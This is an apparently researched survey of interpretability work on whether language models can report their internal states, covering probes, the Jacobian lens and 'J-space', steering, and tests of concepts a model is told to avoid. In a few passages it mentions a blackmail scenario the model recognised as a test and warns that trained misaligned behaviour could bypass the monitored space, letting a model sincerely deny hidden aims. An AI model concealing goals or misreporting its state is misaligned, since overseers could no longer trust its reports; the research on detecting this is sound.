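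The logit lens's readings get worse in the middle of the network because those layers organise information differently from the last layer. The lens may also miss a concept that the model is using but isn't about to say. The Jacobian lens is meant to correct for this by including words that the model may say only later.

### Scoring the reports

Once experimenters have a measurement, they can score a model's answers against it. Suppose a probe finds a concept active in 120 of 200 trials and inactive in the other 80. After each trial, the experimenters ask the model whether the concept was active. They also give a text-only reader the transcript, without the model's answer, and ask the reader to guess.

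| | "Yes" when active (of 120) | "Yes" when inactive (of 80) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.35 |
| Text-only reader | 84 | 24 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 |

The hit rate alone would be misleading. A model that said "yes" in 90% of trials, whatever its state, would have a hit rate of 0.9 without detecting anything. The measure d′ ("d-prime") corrects for this by comparing hits with false alarms:

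d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the model, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.25) is −0.67, so d′ is 1.35. The indiscriminate model would score 0, because its two rates are the same.

The model's d′ of 1.35 is less impressive next to the reader's 1.05. The model agrees with the probe in 150 trials and the reader agrees in 140, while someone who always answered "yes" would agree in 120. So the text is enough to get two thirds of the model's advantage over always answering "yes", which leaves only ten trials to explain. With samples of this size, the difference in d′ has a standard error of about 0.27 if the two sets of errors are independent, so a gap of 0.30 could easily be chance.

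The totals don't show which trials the model got right. The model might give the same answer as the reader in all but ten trials, and so add almost no information, or its answers might be largely unrelated to the reader's. The reader said "no" in 92 trials, and the concept was active in 36 of them. Suppose the model said "yes" in 27 of those 36, but in only 14 of the 56 where the concept was inactive. It would then be detecting the concept in many trials where the reader missed it, and the totals would be the same. Experimenters should therefore group trials by the reader's answer and check whether the model's answers still correlate with the probe's within each group. This applies the idea behind conditional probing to reports.

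The result also depends on how skilled the reader is. A classifier trained on thousands of transcripts may notice patterns that a person would miss, so a model should have to beat the best text-only guesser the experimenters can find.

### The same text gives the same activations

Even if a model's reports were clearly more accurate than the best reader's guesses, that would not prove that the model was reading its own state. A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text. The choice of each next token can be random, but that token then becomes part of the text. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes that the representations a language model computes from a sentence contain exactly the same information about any task as the sentence. They are useful because they make this information easier to extract. An outsider with enough skill and computing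 power could in principle get all of it from the text.

Experimenters who only collect conversations will never see a model's internal state change while the text stays the same. Suppose a model says "yes" whenever its representation of knives is active. It may be responding to the activation or to the words that produced it, and collecting more conversations won't show which, because the two always occur together.

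Only an intervention that leaves the text fixed can show whether the model's answer depends on its internal state or just on the text. Experimenters can ablate the knife vector when the prompt bans knives, or add the vector while the model processes a prompt that doesn't mention them. If adding it makes "yes" more likely, the answer depends on the internal state.

Interventions can mislead too. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong et al., 2025) points out that they can push activations outside the range the model normally produces. The model might then say "yes" because of the disturbance rather than the concept. A useful control is to add an unrelated vector of the same strength, which should disturb the model about as much without making it say "yes" to knives.

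### Asking models to rate their own state

Two sets of experiments have compared reports with activations in detail. Neither involved a concept the model was avoiding, so they address only the more basic question of whether reports track activations at all.

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compares probes with models' numerical ratings of their own state. Its two versions reach very different conclusions, though both cover the same four pairs of concepts: sad and happy, bored and interested, distracted and focused, impulsive and planning. "Happy" refers to a direction in the activations, and the earlier version disclaims any conclusion about felt experience.

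For the earlier version, Martorell and Bianchi had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, answer neutral questions, such as how photosynthesis works, under instructions that evoked one pole of a pair or the other. They subtracted one pole's average activations from the other's to get a direction for each pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash then played the user in 40 conversations of ten turns each. At every turn, they asked Llama to rate itself from 0 to 9 on each concept and compared the rating with the probe's score for Llama's previous reply, written before it saw the question.

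Llama's digits were nearly useless because it tended to give the same one at every turn. Martorell and Bianchi instead averaged all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. For example, a model that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 gets a rating of 7.4. The average recovers information that is lost in the single digit, but an ordinary user would see only the digit.

These finer ratings correlated with the probe scores, with rank correlations of 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for wellbeing, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. Random directions in the activations gave correlations between −0.11 and 0.17. Steering the model towards one pole also moved its ratings in the expected direction. In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations reached 0.93 for wellbeing and 0.96 for interest. Martorell and Bianchi concluded that the models could introspect on these states and that this ability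 can grow with model size.

There were already reasons for doubt. In the 8B model, ratings of focus fell slightly as the probe score rose, and ratings of impulsivity were unrelated to it. The reported improvement with model size also excluded two combinations of model and concept in which steering had moved the ratings the wrong way. Martorell and Bianchi suggested that those probes might be poor, but the models might equally have been unable to report those states.

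The later version, from October 2026, covers eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It also measures the probed state after the rating question and finds that the question shifts that state. The ratings are only weakly related to the probe score before the question, but much more strongly related to the score after it. The relation to the earlier score is no stronger in larger models.

The ratings are also not specific. A model's rating of its interest is related to the probes for the other concepts as much as to the probe for interest, and ratings change little when the question is about the user instead of the model. The earlier version could not have shown this because it compared the probes with random directions, which have no particular meaning. If ratings are more closely related to a probe than to a random direction, they track something meaningful, but it could be as broad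 as how pleasant the conversation is. The probes for the other concepts are a much better control because they test whether the ratings track one concept more than another.

The change in the other result is harder to explain. The earlier version also used scores from before the question, so the timing of the measurement doesn't explain its stronger correlations. They may have been specific to the models and conversations it used. The later version deserves more weight because it covers more models and has stricter controls.

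The ratings may still be informative. Steering suggests that models use these directions when they produce a rating, and a rating could be a reasonably accurate report of the state that the question brings about. But it would be weak evidence of the model's state before the question.

### Predicting labels made from activations

Ji-An and colleagues adapted *neurofeedback*, a technique in which people see a live signal computed from their own brain activity, to avoid asking models to describe their states in words. They took sentences from a dataset of first-person statements about moral and immoral behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that one loves or hates her. They ran each sentence through the model, averaged its activations over the tokens and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction. They then split the results into two groups, labelled 0 and 1.

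The model received a series of labeled sentences, with no explanation of the labels, and had to predict the label of a new sentence. Because the labels came from the model's own activations, Ji-An and colleagues reasoned that it must be monitoring those activations if it predicted the labels correctly.

Ji-An and colleagues used the direction of a probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences, as well as several *principal components*, the directions along which the activations vary most, which needn't have any obvious meaning. Llama-3.1-8B improved as it saw more examples, but it fell well short of an ideal observer. It did best on the moral direction, and did better on components that explained more of the variation. They concluded that models can monitor a "metacognitive space" much smaller than the full space of their activations.

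But a model that never monitored its own state would produce much the same pattern. If the labels separate moral sentences from immoral ones, the model can learn to sort sentences by morality, which should be easier than learning a direction with no clear meaning. Ji-An and colleagues say they don't claim to have found abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples.

Singh and colleagues tested this alternative for the principal components by training linear probes on the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Averaged over a sentence, these vectors convey roughly which words it contains but not how they fit together. The probes predicted the labels about as well as the language model did, and sometimes better, so a reader with little more than a list of the words could have matched the model's supposed reports on itself.

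For the moral direction, the researchers randomly shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. This still produced a definite direction in the activations, but one unrelated to morality. The models' accuracy fell close to that of always giving the more common label.

The first result is more damaging because it shows that the task doesn't require privileged access. It doesn't show that the models lack such access, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a better version of the test might still demonstrate it. The result with shuffled labels is harder to interpret because those labels define an arbitrary direction that the model may never use. Failing to report it is a little like a person failing to report the activity of a random set of neurons. A model might still be able to report on directions it does use, but those tend to have a meaning, so a reader can guess the labels from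 the text.

Aoki and colleagues found another way for a model's reports and probe readings to change together. They tested whether models could control their activations, as Ji-An and colleagues had reported. A model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score computed from its activations, without knowing what the score measured. On a set of film-review sentences, both the probe's reading of the sentence and the model's own judgment of it became more positive over the turns. But both also rose when the scores were random or rewarded negative activations. Something about the long conversation seems to have shifted both, so their agreement isn't evidence that the model was reading its internal state.

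*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) used the intervention that Ji-An and colleagues' prediction test lacked. The researchers gave models a claim that conflicted with what they had learned in training, such as that someone worked in London when the model had learned that he worked in Paris. They measured how strongly each answer was present in the model's activations, sorted these measurements into three levels, and had the model predict the level from labelled examples. Then they injected an activation that represented the prompt's claim, without changing the text. The model now predicted a higher level for that claim and a lower one for its original answer.

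Singh and colleagues found that these levels, too, were partly predictable from the input. They gave a probe only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no sign that any claims were in conflict. For Llama 3 70B, the probe predicted the level correctly for 50% of original answers and 55% of the prompt's claims, compared with 46% and 54% for the model. For Gemma 3 27B, the probe scored 57% and 50%, compared with 48% and 42% for the model. The comparison favours the probe, which learned from 450 examples while the models were given only 30. Still, the models' modest accuracy could be matched without any information about the conflict.

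The injection is stronger evidence than the predictions because the answers changed while the text did not. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may compute its answer from its representations of the two names, and that the injection altered one of them. In that case, the answer depends on the model's internal state without the model monitoring anything. How the model produced the report might not matter to a user who only wanted to know which answer was stronger inside it, but accuracy would, and Gemma 3 27B was right less than half the time.

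## Which of its internal contents can a model put into words?

A probe may find a concept in a model's activations even though the model cannot mention it. In one test from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, past-tense sentences shifted the output of a tense probe by about six standard deviations, but the word "past" still ranked low in the Jacobian lens's list.

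The Anthropic researchers think models report from one small part of their activations, which they call the *J-space*. If they are right, a model can truthfully name a concept it is avoiding only if that concept is in the J-space or enters it when someone asks.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally, illustrates the idea with the name "Michael Jordan". His example appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses Anthropic invited from outside experts. When a model reads the name, it recalls facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago". "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, but the model may well say it later. The Jacobian lens identifies such words by measuring how a small change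 in an activation affects what the model says from then on.

Take h, the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. A tiny change to h spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vector at that position and at later ones. For very small changes the effect is linear, so a matrix of derivatives, known as a Jacobian, describes it. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of h. The Anthropic researchers average these matrices over a thousand text samples and over all pairs of positions in which t′ is the same as t or later:

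J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

A matrix computed from a single prompt would partly reflect that prompt. In a question about a country's capital, for example, strengthening the "France" direction makes the model more likely to say "Paris". Averaging over a thousand unrelated texts should mostly remove these effects, leaving the direction's general tendency to make the model say "France".

To read an activation, the researchers apply this matrix and then the model's usual final step:

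lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U turns it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens.

When the researchers gave the model a prompt that required it to work out the colour of Mars, the Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The *tuned lens*, which learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, listed "red" almost from the start, and "Mars" was hard to find. The Jacobian lens is therefore better for finding concepts that a model uses but doesn't say.

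The matrix W_U J_ℓ also contains a vector for each token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so a combination of enough of these vectors could reproduce any activation. The J-space consists only of what a few of them can reproduce:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k

The amounts c cannot be negative, and k is usually at most 25. The best such combination never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, so by that measure at least 90% of what the model computes lies outside the J-space.

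### Do reports come from the J-space?

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high in the lens's list, and the model said "Soccer". They then ran the prompt again with the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors exchanged at every token position:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the two vectors, c measures how much of each is in h, and σ swaps the two amounts. The rest of h stays the same. After the swap, the model said "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) concludes that the J-space affects the model's computation rather than only recording it.

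This doesn't show that the J-space is special, because any other direction that carried the concept might have worked as well. So the researchers built concept vectors as the first section described for bread, and split each one into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance. They then scaled the two parts to the same size and repeated the swap with each.

Swapping even the remainder had a small effect, perhaps because later layers used it to rebuild the concept inside the J-space. To test this, the researchers repeated the swap while *clamping* the relevant J-space values (holding them at what they would have been without the swap), and the effect disappeared.

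The researchers ran a similar test on two-step questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model has to represent "spider" internally, but it outputs only "8". When they replaced that internal representation with one for "ant", the model output "6".

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the five likeliest answers | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
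|---|---|---|
| Word vectors from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

The method makes the naming results less surprising. The lens defines its vectors by their effect on what the model outputs, so the "Rugby" vector should make the model output "Rugby", and what remains without such vectors should do so much less. Scaling the parts to the same size also favoured the J-space part. It has 6–7% of the variance, and therefore only about a quarter of the concept vector's length, so the researchers had to strengthen it about four times as much as the remainder.

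The clamp has a similar weakness. It acted on every layer, including the last few, where a word's vector is nearly the same as the direction that makes the model output that word. With that direction held fixed, the model could hardly have said "Rugby", whichever part of its activations it was drawing on.

Nanda raises the same worry about the blackmail experiment. After researchers ablated words such as "fake", the model stopped writing that the scenario was a test, but the ablation may have done little more than stop the model from saying those words.

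The two-step questions are more convincing because the model never says the swapped word, but they test reasoning. An experiment on line width comes closer to testing reports. The Anthropic researchers gave the model passages with line breaks at a regular width and asked how many characters a line contained. For one passage it answered "46", or "F" when they asked only for the first letter of the number. They then replaced the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, and the answers became "65" and "S". The model never said a number when it answered "S", so the swap can't have worked just by making a number word more likely. The answers followed the swap reliably across eleven passages.

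Experimenters could ask about avoided concepts in the same way. They could tell a model not to say "knife" and then ask for the first letter of the word it is avoiding. If the model's report depends on the J-space, swapping "knife" for "spoon" there should change the answer from K to S.

### Knowledge that bypasses the J-space

In the experiment described in the first section, a model called a Spanish passage French after a swap but continued it in fluent Spanish. The experiment used eight passages and included two more kinds of task. In one, the model had to infer something from the passage's language, and the swap changed its answer here too. Asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. In the other, the model had to notice an inserted French sentence, and the swap had no such effect.

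The lens listed "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks. So a concept can be in the J-space even when the behaviour it seems to explain relies on another representation of that concept.

That matters for whether a report is grounded. The model's statement that a passage is in Spanish normally agrees with the Spanish it writes, but only because both depend on the same passage. Suppose a model has learned in training to leave knives out of kitchen descriptions, and a user also tells it to. The instruction might put "knife" in the J-space while the trained habit causes the avoidance. The model would correctly say that it is avoiding knives. But if experimenters removed the habit, the model might keep saying so even when knives began to appear in its descriptions.

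The line-width passages show that a concept can also be missing from the J-space while the model uses it. When the model continued a passage, it broke the lines at about the right width, but the lens listed no numbers, and swapping the number vectors didn't move the breaks. The numbers appeared only when the model was asked about them. So a model may be able to report a concept when asked, even if the concept was missing from the J-space before the question. But the question may make the model work out the answer afresh, which anyone with the passage could also do by counting the characters.

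Avoiding a concept on instruction probably involves the J-space. In the France experiment, the model needed the concept's vector in fairly early layers to avoid naming the country, but not to name it. Avoidance learned in training may be different. The Anthropic researchers warn that a misaligned behaviour could become automatic with enough practice and bypass the J-space, although the lens picked up signs of hidden aims in two models trained to have them. If avoiding a concept became automatic in this way, a model could keep candles out of every kitchen description and sincerely deny that it was avoiding anything.

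Nobody can yet predict which behaviours will bypass the J-space. The researchers call these behaviours "automatic", but they admit that it isn't always obvious which tasks are automatic, and suggest that the term could be defined as not depending on the J-space. That definition would make it trivially true that automatic behaviour bypasses the J-space. To find out whether a particular avoidance bypasses it, experimenters would have to swap or ablate the concept and see whether the avoidance changes.

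The researchers also tried removing the ten most active word vectors at each position. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but in the strongest version of the test its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. The researchers spared any word that was among the model's ten likeliest outputs, so it could still say its answer after losing the part of its activations that it supposedly reports from. The test shows which kinds of reasoning need the J-space but provides little evidence about the model's reports.

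### What the lens can miss

The lens has vectors only for concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Blackmail" is not a single token, so it shows up as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. If a model were avoiding a topic like tax evasion, the lens might show nothing recognisable even though the model could easily name it.

The researchers built a *template lens* to deal with this. For each of about 12,700 common words, they averaged the model's activations at the end of passages where that word would naturally come next. The lens listed "blackmail" as a whole word. They also used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, which changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes lists the final answer too early and misses the steps before it.

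The lens may also miss some concepts that have single-word names. In one experiment, the researchers swapped one concept for another in prompts that asked for related facts, such as a country's capital or language. The answer for the new concept ranked first in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but in none of 48 with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a way that doesn't line up with the vectors for number words. In the second case, the model could report a number even though the lens would miss it.

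Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, therefore distinguish the J-space from a hypothetical "W-space" containing everything the model can really access. The W-space might have one representation for dogs and another for sheepdogs, whereas the J-space has separate vectors for "dog", "Dog" and "chien". Butlin and his colleagues accept that the experiments reveal a privileged set of representations but are not convinced that these belong to a single system. Some might be accessible because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they are useful for creative writing, with a separate mechanism for each group.

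If so, results for sports and countries might not apply to avoided concepts. The best evidence for a common mechanism comes from attention heads, which move information between token positions. The researchers identified the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that copy J-space vectors most strongly and faithfully. When they disabled these heads, the model's rate of reporting a concept injected into its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads caused no drop. Butlin and colleagues still find the evidence inconclusive, because the researchers chose the heads by their average scores and each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space.

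### Comparison with the human workspace

The Anthropic researchers borrowed the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. According to *global workspace theory*, many specialised processes in the brain run unconsciously and in parallel. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace, where all these processes can use it and the person can report it. The J-space paper takes no position on whether models feel anything.

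Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed a leading version of the theory, call the finding a landmark. They suggested several further tests, including the kind the France experiment is based on. They also pointed out that the draft they read didn't show *ignition*, the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which information enters the human workspace.

The researchers responded by blending the input vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they were close to those for one country or the other. This change, measured without the lens, came at about the depth where the lens's readouts start to make sense. The result suggests that a faint trace of an avoided concept could be displaced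 by a stronger one before the model could report it, although the researchers didn't use this method to test avoidance.

Dehaene and Naccache also thought that the J-space held too much. The researchers had estimated that about 25 word vectors were active at once, whereas people can hold only three or four items in working memory. Many of those 25 turned out to be aspects of the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared in the lens at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals soon disappeared from the lens.

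If a model avoids a concept while describing a kitchen, that concept could likewise leave the J-space once the conversation moves to football, although the model might recover it through attention when answering a later question.

Dehaene and Naccache suspect that models, like people, have little access to how they reach their results. They cite earlier Anthropic work in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it did it. Results from the lens partly support this. When Claude models calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order, but swapping the vectors for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer. The first addition seems to have happened outside the J-space, and only its result appeared inside. So a model might be able to say what it is avoiding but have to guess why, much as Nisbett and Wilson found people do when they explain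 their judgments.

### Results on other models

Most of this evidence comes from Claude models, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect, but the lens is easy to build for open models. Neuronpedia's online tool *Jacobian lens* offers it for Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen models. When a Qwen model answers the question about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" is at the top of the readout.

Nanda and two junior colleagues tested the claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 text samples to build the lens. Nanda considers the core claims replicated. Swapping words weakly shifted the model's reports in the expected direction, and telling the model to think about something moderately changed what the lens listed. But the tests on planning rhymes and on arithmetic failed, which Nanda says could be due to experimental mistakes or a less capable model.

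The results on two-step questions were also less convincing on Qwen, where swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the unspoken intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If the model's vector for "Paris" is roughly its vector for "France" plus a direction for capital cities, swapping "France" may change the answer even if the model never used France as an intermediate step. In Claude, swapping the unspoken step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which counts against that explanation for Claude. Nanda does not list the split or the clamp among the replicated experiments.

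The Qwen work also shows how much the lens depends on the model's vocabulary. Some of Qwen's tokens are whole Chinese phrases, and on ambiguous sentences the lens listed phrases meaning "what does it mean". Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise puns and other wordplay. An English-language model might have a similar internal state that the lens cannot show because no single token expresses it.

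The LessWrong forum post *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a negative result on a much older and smaller model. The method may be less general than it seems, or GPT-2 may have no J-space. The Anthropic researchers worked mainly with large models and leave open whether small ones have a J-space.

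## Does a concept stay active in a model that is told to avoid it?

Some parts of a language model lower the scores of words that other parts have raised. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how a single attention head does this in GPT-2 Small, an early model with 12 layers.

### How an attention head pushes a word down

Suppose the model has read "All's fair in love and". Its earlier layers tend to favour words that are already in the text, so "love" becomes a strong candidate for the next word. The head, which sits in the second-to-last layer, matches the current candidates against the earlier words and attends to "love" because it is among them. It then adds a vector to the residual stream that points away from "love". In simplified form:

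h ← h − a·c·u

Here u is the direction that raises the score of "love", a is the share of the head's attention on the earlier "love", and c is a positive constant. If "love" scores one point higher than "war" and there are no other candidates, the model gives "love" a probability of 73%. Lowering its score by two points reduces that to 27%, which makes "war" more likely.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes this head as lowering the probability of forbidden words, but the mechanism doesn't depend on a ban. The head lowers a word's probability because the model is about to repeat it. "Do not mention knives" and "Mention the knives" both put "knives" in the text, so the head could make the word less likely after either instruction.

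The push also changes only the vector at the position where the model is choosing its next word. Later tokens can still attend to the unchanged vector at the earlier "love", so the model can drop a word from its candidates without losing the concept.

Copy suppression complicates ablation experiments. If experimenters remove whatever made "love" a candidate, the head also stops suppressing it, so the word's final score changes less than expected. Removing a representation could even make a word more likely, if that representation was what triggered the suppression. This would fit the France experiment, where ablating the country's vector made the model worse at avoiding it, but nobody has identified the components responsible for that result.

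### Probing a model under a ban

GPT-2 Small does not reliably follow instructions, so it can't show what a ban does. Ramnauth and Scassellati studied bans in Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote 136 short requests, such as "Describe an arctic environment", and gave each to the model in five versions. One was the request alone. The other four added an instruction to include a concept such as "white bear", a ban that named the concept, a ban that described it without naming it, or a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers.

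They also trained probes at every layer to distinguish text about each concept from similar text without it. The table gives the average probe scores, from 0 to 1, at the layers where the ban by name differed most from the bare request.

| Activations probed | Layer | Bare request | Ban by description | Ban by name | Instruction to include |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for the concept | 4 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
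| Average of all tokens | 1 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Last token | 3 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

At these layers, the concept was at least as easy to detect under a ban as under an instruction to include it, but this was not the general pattern. At the tokens for the concept, from layer 8 upwards, the scores were 0.82 to 0.86 under a ban, 0.87 to 0.90 under an instruction to include it, and 0.14 to 0.28 for the bare request. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that scores are usually highest when the concept is mentioned, lower when it is suppressed, and much lower still when it is absent.

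Much of that gap may come from the prompt's wording. At layer 0, before the model has done any processing, the probes for the concept's tokens scored 0.80 both when the prompt banned the concept and when it told the model to include it. A probe can therefore score that high just by detecting the words "white bear".

The last-token result has a similar problem. In the example prompts, the ban ends with the concept's name ("Do not mention white bear."), while the instruction to include it continues after the name ("Include white bear in the description."). Early layers could pass information between neighbouring tokens, so the difference between 0.67 and 0.37 may reflect only how close the name was to the last token.

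The ban by description doesn't name the concept. Its probe score in Llama, averaged over all layers, was 0.55, compared with 0.14 for the bare request and 0.77 for the instruction to include the concept. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT, two other small open models, showed the same order. This is better evidence that the models represent the concept and not just its name. But a phrase like "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" should activate the concept of polar bears whether or not the sentence forbids them. Isolating the effect of the ban would have required a comparison with an instruction to *include* the large white mammal.

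Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured attention. Overall, the model attended slightly less to the concept's tokens when told to avoid the concept than when told to include it. A few heads in the middle layers attended more to those tokens under the ban. The largest increase was in a layer 14 head, which gave them about seven percentage points more of its attention. That head also stood out when they compared the ban with an unrelated one, but they had only seven pairs for this comparison, and in a model with more than a thousand heads, one could stand out by chance. Disabling the head would show whether it helps keep the word out.

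### Does the forbidden concept leak into the text?

If a forbidden concept is active, it might affect what the model writes even when the word never appears. Ramnauth and Scassellati noticed that models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. They measured this leakage by scoring how similar each response was in meaning to the concept.

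| Version of the request | Average similarity to the concept | Responses naming the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 0.275 | 10% |
| Ban by name | 0.284 | 0% |
| Ban by description | 0.282 | 0% |
| Unrelated ban | 0.299 | 12% |
| Instruction to include | 0.395 | 48% |

Responses under a ban were slightly closer to the forbidden concept than responses to the bare request, and the difference was statistically significant. Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret this as leakage. But banning an unrelated concept had a larger effect. Forbidding flowers moved descriptions of the Arctic at least twice as far towards polar bears as forbidding polar bears did. Perhaps any extra instruction keeps a response closer to its topic, and the ban on polar bears then removes part of that increase. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because some responses under the unrelated ban named the concept outright,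 but nearly as many responses to the bare request did too.

The zeros in the table are also weaker evidence than they appear, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded responses that broke the ban. They report 375 responses for the ban by name and 408 for the bare request. If all 33 missing responses broke the ban, the true rate was about 8%, only slightly below the 10% with no ban.

Mann and colleagues measured the risk of a slip more directly. Their dataset, ReboundBench, contains about 5,000 prompts, each with a topic, a ban and up to 1,024 tokens of other text. One prompt asks for something about farm animals, forbids sheep and goes on to talk about cows and pigs. At the end of each prompt, they recorded how likely the forbidden word was to come next. They did this for nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, and calculated a "rebound":

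Δ = log₂ p(word, after this much text) − average log₂ p(word, after the longest texts)

A rebound of 3 means the word was eight times as likely as it was after the longest texts. In nearly every model, the rebound was positive soon after the ban, but GPT-OSS-20B showed almost none. The rebound was generally stronger when the text in between was about the topic than when it repeated earlier material.

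The rebound may have little to do with forbidding. Language models tend to repeat recent words, and a ban on sheep puts "sheep" in the text. The word would probably become less likely with distance even if the prompt had said "Sheep are mammals". Mann and colleagues included a comparison condition without the ban, but it left out the word too. They would also need prompts that mention the word without forbidding it.

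To find the components responsible, they also disabled attention heads one at a time in Llama 3 8B Instruct. About 30% of the heads lowered the forbidden word's score and 27% raised it. Roughly 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The heads that lowered the score most were around layers 8 to 13, and those that raised it most were around layers 12 to 17. As with copy suppression, these heads may be responding to the word's presence in the text rather than to the ban.

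### Copying a sentence without thinking of aquariums

Lindsey's "aquariums" test avoids some of these problems by measuring activations only while the model copies an unrelated sentence. In most of the Claude models, activation along the forbidden concept's vector stayed somewhat above baseline. Three later projects repeated the test on open models and found an even smaller effect.

*Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B* used 50 concepts and 50 sentences, and added a condition in which the prompt never mentioned the concept. Compared with that condition, "Think about blood" strengthened the vector for blood, mostly in the second half of the network. "Don't think about blood" strengthened it only slightly, at most a tenth as much. Sparse autoencoder features gave much the same result.

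The project's third measurement used a network that describes an activation in words. A language model then scored each description from 0 to 100 for how clearly it referred to the concept.

| Instruction | Average over tokens | Highest token in each sentence, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Think about it | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about it | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| No mention | 0.04 | 0.2 |

Under a ban, the concept showed up only in occasional spikes on single tokens.

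*Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* covers 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. When the models were told "don't think" about a concept, its activation was close to baseline, though often slightly above it. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* compares "don't think" with no instruction in 25 models and finds almost no difference. Even at the layer where each model suppressed the concept most, hardly any model pushed it below its normal level. Choosing that layer makes suppression look as strong as possible, and it could miss layers where the concept was slightly above normal.

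Results from the Jacobian lens are less clear-cut. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude models copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits, and "orange" topped the lens's list partway through "crookedly". As the first section described, telling a model "do not think about X" kept the concept off the list little better than merely mentioning it, and calling the concept irrelevant worked better. Even then, the concept appeared more often than with no instruction, though far less often than when the model had to concentrate on it.

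These rates depend on how the researchers counted. They counted a trial as positive if the concept ranked first at any layer for any copied token, so a single spike was enough. The vector measurements are averages over many tokens, so one spike makes little difference to them. The two results are therefore compatible, although the models also differed.

Which instruction works best may also depend on the measurement. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* tested the "irrelevant" wording on open models and found that it gave no more control over the concept's vector than "don't think" did. The wording may affect only the J-space, or its advantage may be specific to Claude.

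### Why do the probes and the copying tests disagree?

Ramnauth and Scassellati's probes easily detected the forbidden concept, while most of the copying tests detected little trace of it. One reason is that the probes covered the prompt, which contained the concept's name or a description of it, whereas the copying tests covered only what the model wrote.

The tasks also differ in how much avoidance they require. A model copying "The bus was crowded, but I found a seat near the back" has no reason to mention bread, so it has nothing to avoid. A model describing a kitchen without mentioning knives has to keep avoiding them, because knives would naturally come up.

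In 2,500 "don't think" trials, Gemma 3 27B changed the wording of four sentences, all of which contained the word it had been told not to think about. When the concept was bread, it turned "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" into "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment." It also replaced "baking" and "oven", which the instruction had not mentioned. The model apparently still had access to the instruction and could apply it to related words, even though its activations on other sentences looked almost as if there had been no ban.

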